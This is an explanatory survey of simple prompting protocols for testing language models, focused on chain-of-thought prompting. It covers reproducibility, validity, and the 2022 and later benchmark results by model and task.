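# Simple prompting protocols for testing language models: reproducibility, experimental control and validity

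## What a prompting protocol is and how it is judged

A prompting protocol is a procedure for testing a language model through the text it receives. A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing how likely each possible next word is. The evaluator inserts a test question into fixed wording, sends the whole text (the prompt) to the model, finds the final answer in the reply and scores it. A simple protocol adds only a general instruction or a few worked examples to the question. The model gets no further training, no tools and no second attempt.

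The best-documented case is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning (the chain of thought) before it gives a final answer. An answer without this reasoning is called a direct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described the technique and reported the first gains from it. Researchers have since used short prompts to compare models, find out which problems written reasoning helps with, and study how models behave.

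Running such a test takes little skill. Interpreting the score is harder because the score depends on every step of the protocol, not just the prompt.

### From question to score

A model builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, have a compact notation for the test. If q is the question and I(q) is the prompt built around it, then

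y is drawn from p(y | I(q)), and a = extract(y).

Here y is the reply, p(y | I(q)) is the probability of that reply given the prompt, and extract is the rule or program that finds the final answer a in the reply. The evaluator gives a score of 1 if a matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and accuracy is the average score over all the questions. The effect of a prompt, called the gain, is accuracy with that prompt minus accuracy in a comparison condition, the baseline. The gain is given in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 55% is a gain of 15 points.

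Every symbol stands for something the evaluator has to fix and write down. I is the template, the wording and layout that stay the same from question to question. The letter p stands for one version of one model, as served by one provider. "Drawn" covers the sampling settings, above all the temperature. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at higher settings it sometimes takes a less probable one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts all of this as the evaluation protocol, along with the choice of test questions and the scoring. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Two teams that use the same prompt but different extraction rules are running different tests.

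### One question under three prompts

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a grade-school problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? The correct answer is 9.

The direct-answer prompt is few-shot, meaning that it places solved examples before the question. In the illustrated example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the solution is a single sentence giving the answer, 11. The cafeteria question follows, and the model continues the pattern by replying with a single sentence. The printed reply gives the answer as 27, which scores 0.

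The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt has the same example and the same question. Only the solution to the tennis-ball problem changes: it now states that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, and then closes with the same sentence as before. The model's reply takes the same form. It works out 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and ends with the answer 9, which scores 1. (One pair of replies illustrates the method and is no evidence for it.)

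The change could matter because each token depends on all the text before it, as the notation shows. Under the direct-answer prompt, the model has to produce the final number almost immediately, with only the prompt to work from. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, the intermediate result, 3, is already in the text when the model adds 6. Wei and colleagues make the general point that a model can break a problem into steps and spend more computation on problems that need more steps.

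A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) give the model the question and begin its answer with "Let's think step by step." The model continues from there. For the cafeteria question, it should write out the same two sums, but the prompt has no example of how to state the final answer, so the evaluator prompts a second time. The second prompt consists of the first prompt, the model's reasoning, and the opening "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. The extraction rule takes the first number in that completion, so from "probably 375 and 376" it takes 375. A few-shot prompt needs no second round because its examples already include the closing sentence, but someone has to write those examples and fit them to the task.

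The way an answer is extracted from a reply can decide the result. The chain-of-thought reply to the cafeteria question opens by restating that there were 23 apples, so a rule that took the first number in the reply would return 23 and mark a correct solution wrong. The same rule would correctly extract the number from the one-sentence direct answer, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that reasoning hurts performance. For few-shot replies, Kojima and colleagues avoid this by looking for the text after "The answer is" and, where that phrase is missing, searching backwards from the end. The example supports the view in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) that extraction is part of the definition of a benchmark, the standard set of questions used to compare models.

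### Can anyone get the result again?

Reproduction means recovering a reported result, either from the original data or by rerunning the original protocol on the same model. For example, a second team reproduces a chain-of-thought result if it runs the same questions through the published template on the same model version and gets the reported accuracy. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, questions or models. The team replicates the result if it writes 500 new word problems and finds that including worked reasoning in the examples again raises accuracy.

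This usage follows the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), but it is not universal. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, reverse the two terms, using replicability for the same data, code and model, and reproducibility for new data. They use a third term, robustness, for the same data under different models, versions or prompts. A reader who sees a claim that a prompting result "replicates" should therefore check what the second team held constant.

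For ordinary computation, the National Academies expect a second result to be nearly identical to the first in many cases. That standard is fair when a team rescores saved replies, but it doesn't suit reruns of the model, which draw new replies each time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a rerun succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results, which requires several runs from both the original team and the second one. Greedy decoding does not remove the variation entirely. The International Network warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

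Providers of commercial models update them and withdraw old versions, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a new version may not behave like its predecessor. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) places reruns on a changed model in a grey area: they are not reproductions, because the model is no longer the original, but they don't meet the definition of a replication either. If a rerun gives a different result, the difference alone doesn't show whether the original claim was fragile or the model had changed. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a team can keep the exact version and run it again.

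### Does the result mean what it seems to mean?

Experimental control means keeping everything the same between conditions except the factor under study. The two few-shot prompts for the cafeteria question make a controlled comparison if only the solution to the tennis-ball problem differs and the model version, temperature, length limit and question stay the same. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review written for psychologists, gives the example of a study that runs its two conditions at different temperatures and then attributes the difference in results to the wording. The cause is also in doubt when the prompts are in two languages or differ greatly in length.

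Experimental control can show that a change in the prompt caused a change in the score, but not what the score measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is named after. A test of "arithmetic reasoning" made of word problems that circulate on the web has poor construct validity if the model was trained on them and recalls the answers. A test can also underestimate an ability. If a model reaches the length limit halfway through a correct calculation, its score of 0 reflects the limit rather than a lack of arithmetic ability.

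A score can be perfectly reproducible and still invalid. Lin compares such a score to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time. But an unstable score limits validity, and psychologists calculate the limit from a test's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from measurement noise. The test's correlation with anything outside it cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the highest observable correlation is about 0.63, even if the outside criterion contains no error. Repeatability is therefore worth establishing before validity.

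External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other prompts, tasks and models, and in real use. A gain on apple and tennis-ball problems has external validity for a shop's stock system if the same instruction also helps with questions as staff type them, including misspellings and irrelevant details. External validity differs from construct validity, because a set of word problems may measure grade-school arithmetic very well and still predict little about stock-keeping.

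### What a short prompt buys and what it costs

Short general prompts are appealing mostly for practical reasons. Wei and colleagues note that a prompt-only method requires no large training dataset and lets a single copy of a model perform many tasks. Kojima and colleagues use one sentence, unchanged, for arithmetic, commonsense questions and logic puzzles. Anyone can print such a prompt in full, copy it exactly and run it on any model that accepts text, including models built after the prompt was written. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, says that automated tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that consistent practices for making such tests valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

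A fixed sentence also leaves the evaluator less room to tune the prompt until the test comes out well, but only if the evaluator chose the sentence beforehand. Trying a prompt takes so little effort that a team can run dozens of wordings and settings and report the one that worked. Lin lists this practice among the threats to sound statistics.

The drawback of identical prompts is that they can affect models differently. "Let's think step by step" may transform the replies of a model that would otherwise answer in one word, but do almost nothing to a model that writes out its reasoning by default. Sprague and colleagues observe that chat systems already default to a chain of thought on reasoning problems. Asking for the answer alone may not prevent this, and the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026, *Spontaneous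 reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*). The evaluator then controls the request but not the reasoning under study.

A short prompt may also show less than the model can do. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability or behaviour it has, and a single general sentence does this weakly compared with prompts tuned to the task, tools or further training. The International Network's guide describes the resulting conflict. Scoring should be the same for every model, but whether the prompt should be too depends on the question, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular sentence helps must hold it constant, while one who wants to know the most a model can achieve should expect to adapt the prompt to each model, which takes more work and is harder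 for others to repeat. The wording that scores best may also be unrealistic, because no user would type it.

### Measuring ability and studying behaviour

A prompting protocol can test capability or propensity, and what counts as a good prompt depends on which one the evaluator wants to measure. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how it tends to behave when it could behave in several ways. The cafeteria question can be used to test both. A capability test measures whether the model can work out that 9 apples remain. A propensity test could add a remark from the user, "I think it's 27," and measure how often the model then gives up the correct answer to agree with the user. The evaluator would remove this remark from a capability test because it could distort the result, but its effect is what the propensity test studies.

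To measure a tendency, the evaluator keeps the same notation but replaces the score for correctness with a function b(y) that equals 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The average of b(y) over many replies estimates how often the behaviour occurs under the prompt I(q), and the estimate applies only to that prompt. One correct solution is good evidence that a model can solve a problem, provided the model neither guessed nor remembered it, while a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor. A tendency is a frequency, so a single reply is weak evidence about it, whether or not the reply shows the behaviour. Greedy decoding makes a test easy to repeat, but it may not represent how the model behaves in ordinary use.

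Stronger prompting is the natural remedy for a weak capability test, but it can spoil a test of behaviour. Lin gives the example of risk aversion. If the prompt says too little about the task, the model may simply calculate expected values, which is not what the researcher meant to study. If the prompt spells out how to respond, the test measures how well the model follows instructions.

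## What chain-of-thought prompting achieved in 2022, model by model

Two papers from 2022 showed how much a short prompt can change a test score. Wei and colleagues put worked reasoning into the examples before each question, and Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with a single sentence. Both papers report large gains on multi-step arithmetic problems, as well as less familiar results in which the prompt had no effect or lowered accuracy.

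### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues wrote solutions to eight short word problems by hand and placed the same eight before every question on four arithmetic benchmarks. For a fifth, the multiple-choice AQuA, they used four examples from its training set. The baseline examples showed only the final answers. The team did not tune the eight solutions to raise the scores. They used greedy decoding to generate one reply per question from each model (taking a majority vote over many sampled replies came later). For the LaMDA models, they averaged the scores over five random orders of the examples. Order made little difference for LaMDA, so they used a single order for the other models.

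The five model families were UL2, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training, so "137B" means 137 billion parameters. For GPT-3, Wei and colleagues used text-davinci-002 and presumed its size. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and gains in percentage points on all five benchmarks.

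| Largest model tested | GSM8K, direct answer (%) | GSM8K, chain of thought (%) | Gain: GSM8K | Gain: SVAMP | Gain: ASDiv | Gain: AQuA | Gain: MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +3.1 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +6.5 | −4.9 | +14.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +11.0 | +14.4 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 | +6.5 | +6.4 | +15.8 | +13.9 |
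| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 | +9.6 | +1.8 | +10.6 | +14.2 |

GSM8K, the benchmark people usually quote, is the outlier. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the three strongest models' scores by 31 to 43 points on GSM8K but by only 1 to 10 points on SVAMP and ASDiv, where the models already answered about 65% to 75% of the problems correctly without it.

PaLM's 56.9% also beat the previous best result on GSM8K, 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model with further training on such problems and a second model to check its solutions. The difference is about 25 problems, so the two systems were roughly level. PaLM used only eight examples and no extra training, which is more impressive than its small lead.

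Wei and colleagues checked the reasoning in some of the replies. Of 50 LaMDA replies with the right answer on GSM8K, all but one or two had correct reasoning. Of 50 with a wrong answer, 8% contained only a calculation error, 16% put a wrong number into an otherwise correct solution, and 22% left out one step. The remaining 54% had more serious faults, mostly misreadings of the question. Passing the model's equations to a calculator therefore helped only a little, raising PaLM's score from 56.9% to 58.6%.

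The method also worked outside arithmetic, with examples written for each task. PaLM 540B rose from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, and from 49.0% to 65.3% at working out dates. One artificial task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". LaMDA 137B went from 5.8% to 77.5% on two-word names. PaLM 540B reached 63.0% on four-word names, although its examples used only two-word names and it failed when it answered directly. Wei and colleagues call tasks like this "toy tasks" because the examples contain the complete procedure, which the model only has to repeat with new letters.

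### Where the prompt failed

Chain-of-thought prompting hardly changed scores on one-step problems. On SingleOp, the part of MAWPS that needs a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with and without it, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. These models had little room to improve. LaMDA 137B had more, but it rose only from 73.2% to 76.2%, which removed 11% of its errors. On MultiArith, the part of MAWPS that needs several operations, LaMDA rose from 7.6% to 44.9%, which removed 40% of its errors. So the gain seems to depend on the number of steps as well as the room for improvement.

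LaMDA's fall on AQuA, from 25.5% to 20.6%, is weak evidence that reasoning did harm. AQuA has five options per question, so guessing gives an average score of 20%. The test has only 254 questions, so the fall amounts to about 12 questions, and a score near 25% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. LaMDA may have been guessing under both prompts.

The losses on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, are harder to dismiss. GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex from 82.3% to 77.9%, while PaLM 540B gained 1.8 points. Kojima and colleagues tested the same GPT-3 model with their own prompt and also found a loss, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the measured loss may come from questions with more than one defensible answer. In one of their examples, the question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When the model answered directly, it chose the reference answer,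 "child's room". With their prompt, it wrote that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, and answered "house".

Small models mostly lost accuracy. On GSM8K, the 8B version of LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, the 6.7B version of GPT-3 from 4.0% to 2.4%, and PaLM 8B from 4.9% to 4.1%. These models could barely do the problems to begin with, so the losses amount to between 10 and 21 questions. The smallest LaMDA model, with 420 million parameters, fell much further on AQuA, from 23.5% to 8.3%, which is well below chance. A model can score that low if many of its replies contain no usable option. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never arrived at an answer that the scoring program could read. Part of the loss therefore comes from unfinished replies, which are weak evidence about the models' arithmetic.

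### Does the effect need a very large model?

Wei and colleagues concluded from these results that chain-of-thought prompting is an emergent ability of scale. They wrote that it helps only in models of around 100 billion parameters and hurts most models below 10 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the source of the term "emergent ability", defines it as an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

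Wei and colleagues examined 45 errors by PaLM 62B to find out what the extra size of PaLM 540B contributed. They classified 20 as misreadings, 18 as missing steps and 7 as other errors. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of each kind. In one problem, someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

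In "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", the model size at which the prompt began to help varied by task, so the results do not fit a threshold of 100 billion parameters well. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 62B rose from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K but lost 1.5 points on SVAMP. UL2, with only 20 billion parameters, rose from 34.2% to 51.4% on CommonsenseQA.

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting also varied with the prompt and the model's training. PaLM 62B gained 3.5 points on GSM8K with Kojima and colleagues' single sentence, compared with 20.3 with the eight examples. An evaluator who had tried only the sentence might have concluded that a 62B model was too small to benefit. On MultiArith, the same sentence raised the original 175B GPT-3 from 3.3% to 19.0%, and text-davinci-002, a later version trained to follow instructions, from 17.7% to 78.7%.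 If the two models are the same size, as Wei and colleagues presume, the difference must come from training. Wei and colleagues also warn that size is often correlated with other factors, such as the amount of training computation.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised the broader objection that emergent abilities may be a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sets this argument against the original claim. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves the problem with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model improves smoothly, but all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in measured results, where accuracy jumps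 while the probability a model assigns to the correct text rises smoothly.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smoother metrics do not settle whether sudden jumps in ability are real. On a multiple-choice question, a model can assign more probability to the correct option without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. The paper also objects to the Brier score, a measure of how close a forecast's probabilities are to the outcome, because it depends partly on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. In the paper's results, abilities appear once a model's training loss (its error in predicting text) falls below a certain point, even under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps but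 not others.

This dispute matters most to someone forecasting what the next model will do. Someone deciding whether to use the prompt needs whole answers to be right, however smoothly the underlying probabilities change. Ariel and colleagues' direct retest on newer models is better evidence for that decision. They tested the sentence used by Kojima and colleagues on 29 models with at most 35 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the one-third of models that benefited most gained an average of 68.9 points. Six larger models, four of them with 70 billion parameters or more, had gains within the range of the smaller ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

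The 100-billion figure therefore described the models of 2022 and doesn't hold in general. The weaker claim, that larger models gain more, depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues compared models of different sizes within eight series, each from one developer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, gains grew with size in seven series when the baseline only asked for a direct answer (a requested baseline). They grew in four series when the evaluator began the answer for the model and stopped the model after a few words (a forced baseline). On the logic and language tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, gains grew with size in six series with the requested baseline and in all eight with the forced baseline.

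### One sentence instead of eight examples

Kojima and colleagues called the model twice, first for the reasoning and then for the answer. The phrase "Let's think step by step" was the same for every task, but the answer phrase in the second call had six versions, depending on the answer format. For multiple-choice questions with five options, it was "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The baseline used a similar answer phrase without the reasoning step.

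They tested 12 datasets and 17 models, though not every model on every dataset. Only text-davinci-002 took all 12 tests:

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Direct answer (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | arithmetic, several steps | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic, several steps | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| AQuA | algebra, multiple choice | 22.4 | 33.5 | +11.1 |
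| SVAMP | arithmetic, varied wording | 58.8 | 62.1 | +3.3 |
| SingleEq | easy arithmetic | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 |
| AddSub | addition and subtraction | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 |
| Last letters | join the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 | +57.4 |
| Coin flip | track a coin through four turns | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 |
| Shuffled objects | track three objects that change places | 31.3 | 52.4 | +21.1 |
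| Date understanding | work out a date | 49.3 | 67.5 | +18.2 |
| StrategyQA | yes/no questions with hidden steps | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |

The gains on coin flip and StrategyQA are inflated. Both tests have yes/no answers, so a baseline near 13% is far worse than guessing. A plainer answer phrase raised the baseline to about 54% on each test. Compared with this higher baseline, chain-of-thought prompting still produced a large gain on coin flip but none on StrategyQA.

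The effect also appeared outside OpenAI's models. PaLM 540B was tested on four of the arithmetic benchmarks, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 23.4% to 36.1% on AQuA, but stayed at 63.1% on SVAMP. The other 15 models were tested on one benchmark each. The smaller ones gained little or nothing. OPT 13B, for example, fell from 3.7% to 2.2% on MultiArith.

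Without worked examples, the model sometimes kept calculating after it had reached the correct answer. In one problem, 15 people, 8 of them children, eat at a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and children eat free. The model correctly worked out that 7 adults cost $35, then added the 8 children and answered $43. With worked examples, the same model stopped at 35. Other replies only restated the question, and at least one hit the 128-token limit before reaching an answer.

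Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that they could not inspect these models' training data, which may have included the test problems. They consider memorisation unlikely because the gains appeared in several large models and on tasks other than arithmetic. Memorised answers should also have helped the direct-answer baseline. The case against memorisation is weaker if the training data included full solutions, since a prompt for reasoning might then help a model reproduce them.

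### Examples or a sentence?

Kojima and colleagues also ran the eight examples of Wei and colleagues on text-davinci-002, which allows a comparison on one model:

| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Direct answer, 8 examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Chain of thought, 2 examples | 84.8 | 41.3 |
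| Chain of thought, 8 examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Chain of thought, 8 examples and the sentence | 92.8 | 51.5 |

The sentence alone produced about four fifths of this model's total gain on GSM8K, and two worked examples added almost nothing. Examples without reasoning helped far less than the sentence alone.

Results for other models were less consistent. PaLM 540B scored 43.0% on GSM8K with the sentence and 56.9% with eight examples, but its scores on AQuA were nearly equal, at 36.1% and 35.8%. The earlier OpenAI model text-davinci-001 scored higher on MultiArith with the sentence (47.8%) than with examples (36.8%). Examples usually gave the higher score in 2022, but an evaluator could not assume they would do so for an untested model.

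With the sentence, the evaluator doesn't have to write examples, but each question requires a second call to the model. The sentence also avoids the risk of using examples that don't suit the task, which can eliminate most of the gain. When Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from CommonsenseQA before MultiArith problems, accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for arithmetic examples. (The arithmetic examples scored 93.0% in their main comparison, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) The sentence alone scored 78.7%, far better than the CommonsenseQA examples.

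The same CommonsenseQA examples reduced accuracy less on AQuA, where it was 31.9%, compared with 39.0% with matching examples. Both datasets are multiple choice, and Kojima and colleagues infer that the models learned the answer format from the examples more than the task itself. That is plausible, though AQuA scores also had less room to fall, since guessing would get 20% right.

However, examples can come from a different dataset, though it is risky to use ones written for a different kind of question. Wei and colleagues used the same eight hand-written problems for four arithmetic benchmarks. They also tested LaMDA 137B on MAWPS with three random sets of eight examples from GSM8K's training problems. The model scored between 54% and 61% with these, compared with 57.9% with the hand-written examples and 43.2% when it answered directly.

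### What a second team can still run

Wei and colleagues printed their prompts in full and released the inputs, reference answers and replies for LaMDA 137B. Kojima and colleagues published their code. This was enough for others to check the work at the time, and the comparison above includes such a check. Using the same eight examples on text-davinci-002, Kojima and colleagues got 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith, compared with 46.9% and 91.7% for Wei and colleagues. The direct-answer scores agreed almost exactly. The result reproduced well, since these differences of one or two points are small compared with the gains of 31 and 58 points from chain-of-thought prompting.

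Nobody can repeat that check through OpenAI's public service today. Wei and colleagues described their GPT-3 results as "fully reproducible" because anyone could pay to use the model. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for text-davinci-002, the smaller GPT-3 models in both papers and the original GPT-3. It lists two dates for the Codex model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* gives 14 June 2024 as the end date for existing copies of text-davinci-002 and the Codex model on Microsoft's cloud service. The replacements OpenAI recommended for text-davinci-002 and the original GPT-3 also had a shutdown date, 28 September 2026.

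Google had not released LaMDA or PaLM when the papers appeared. A second team can rescore the saved replies from LaMDA 137B, which would expose scoring mistakes, but this would not show whether the model would give similar replies again.

Five of the 17 models that Kojima and colleagues tested were available for download: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, T0 and OPT. Anyone with a copy can still run the original protocol on them, but the sentence had no useful effect on these models, which scored between 1.3% and 3.2% on MultiArith. A team can therefore still reproduce the failures, but testing the successes requires a replication that runs the published prompts on newer models, as Ariel and colleagues did.

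## Which tasks and newer models still gain from chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting helps most on problems that involve calculation or logical derivation, and much less on others. Results from 2022 already suggested this, with large gains on GSM8K and losses on CommonsenseQA, but they came from a few benchmarks. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues checked the pattern on a much larger scale by pooling published results and then running their own tests.

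### The gain depends on the task

The meta-analysis covered 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024, of which 110 compared a chain of thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. A chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three kinds of task, accuracy averaged 45.5% with direct answers and 56.9% with a chain of thought. On all other tasks, it averaged 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with a chain of thought.

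Sprague and colleagues do not count that last difference, 0.7 points, as a success for the prompt. A chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, so a fair comparison would allow the same amount of computation for direct answers, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. Selective publication probably doesn't explain the pattern either. If researchers tend to report the tasks on which a prompt worked, the published gains are too high, and the true gain on the other tasks is even closer to zero.

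The new tests covered 14 models and 20 datasets, with prompts similar to Kojima and colleagues' sentence. Sprague and colleagues fitted the extraction rule to each dataset and model, and checked that the direct answers came early in the reply. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On commonsense questions and reading comprehension, it scored about the same as asking for a direct answer. Few-shot prompts produced the same pattern.

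Chain-of-thought prompting also helps with some tasks outside mathematics and logic. Sprague and colleagues tested each model's gain on 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and everyday reasoning. They found statistically significant gains in 59 of the 182 comparisons, using a strict threshold (p below 0.00027) to account for the number of comparisons. Twenty-six of these gains were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Another 16 were on StrategyQA and MuSR, whose designers built the questions to need several steps.

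### Why an equals sign predicts the gain

MMLU mixes physics and algebra with history and law, so Sprague and colleagues looked for the questions that produced the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. They sorted questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. For the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as chain-of-thought answers.

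The equals sign is a crude but effective marker of calculation. It has limited use for planning a test, because an evaluator often has to generate the reasoning before knowing whether it contains one. Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when chain-of-thought prompting would help on the non-mathematical questions.

They then asked which part of a calculation benefits, by separating planning from execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says that this is 20% too many. Planning turns the problem into an equation, 1.2 × n = 48. Execution solves it, n = 48 / 1.2 = 40. Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan as a short Python program, or as logical formulas for logic problems, and then got the answer from the plan in three ways:

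- The model gave the answer immediately after writing the plan.
- The model worked through the plan step by step.
- Python or a theorem prover ran the plan.

On many datasets and models, having a plan accounted for little of the gain from chain of thought. Accuracy rose much more when the model also worked through the plan, and in most cases it was highest when software carried out the plan instead. Sprague and colleagues therefore call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. This also explains why chain of thought helps little on commonsense questions. One CommonsenseQA item asks where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day. A model that knows about waterfalls can answer without keeping track of any intermediate results.

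A similar split appears in reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, without being told to. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared such models with non-reasoning versions across 151 runs on seven benchmarks. They divided the accuracy gained, in points, by the ratio of tokens used, so a gain of 10 points for five times as many tokens scores 2. The average score was highest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and low on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Programming problems also scored well, as did IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. The benefit therefore seems to depend on having several steps that constrain each other, which mathematics usually has and recall usually lacks. (AIME has only 30 questions, and the two versions of a commercial model may differ in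 more than reasoning.)

### What later training changed

In 2022, evaluators usually had to ask a model for reasoning to get it. Developers have since trained models on many step-by-step solutions, and many models now write out their steps when given only the problem. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, illustrate how models differ with a problem about mixing two fruit drinks, where the correct answer is 15 litres of water. Mathstral-7B, which was trained for mathematics, worked through the quantities and answered 15. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, first answered 16, then calculated 15, but returned to 16 after further reasoning. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the contrast, and Llama reasons well on some others.

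A model can need to write out its reasoning without needing a prompt to do so. Studies of newer models remove different parts of the prompt, and their results are easy to misread if it isn't clear which part each study removed.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with worked examples to a zero-shot prompt without them, and every prompt told the model to reason step by step. They tested recent open-weight models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 series, on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, and tried several published methods for choosing eight examples. Adding examples usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and the few improvements from varying the number of examples were about 0.2 points. Examples written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, did somewhat better than ordinary ones but seldom beat the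 instruction alone.

Qwen2.5-72B seemed to make little use of the examples. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in them with "XXX", its accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The older Llama-2-7B and original Qwen-7B improved significantly with examples, as did the very small Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not, although it is less than a quarter of the size of Qwen-7B. Size therefore cannot explain which models need examples, and newer training is the more likely explanation.

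Pushkin and colleagues also tested models without the instruction. Their settings on GSM8K included the problem alone, the problem with the sentence "Let's think step by step", and the problem with 1 to 16 worked examples from the dataset. The last column of the table shows the best result from any setting with dataset examples.

| Model | Problem only (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Best with dataset examples (%) |
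|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Adding examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points compared with the bare problem, but Qwen2.5's by only 1 point. (The paper's text gives Qwen2.5's loss as about 5 points, but its full results include a better few-shot score than the one quoted there.) Pushkin and colleagues suggest that examples written by people distract a well-trained model, because it has to imitate their style and format while solving the problem. Consistent with this explanation, Mathstral scored up to 85.5%, close to its best score without examples, when it was given examples it had generated itself using the step-by-step sentence.

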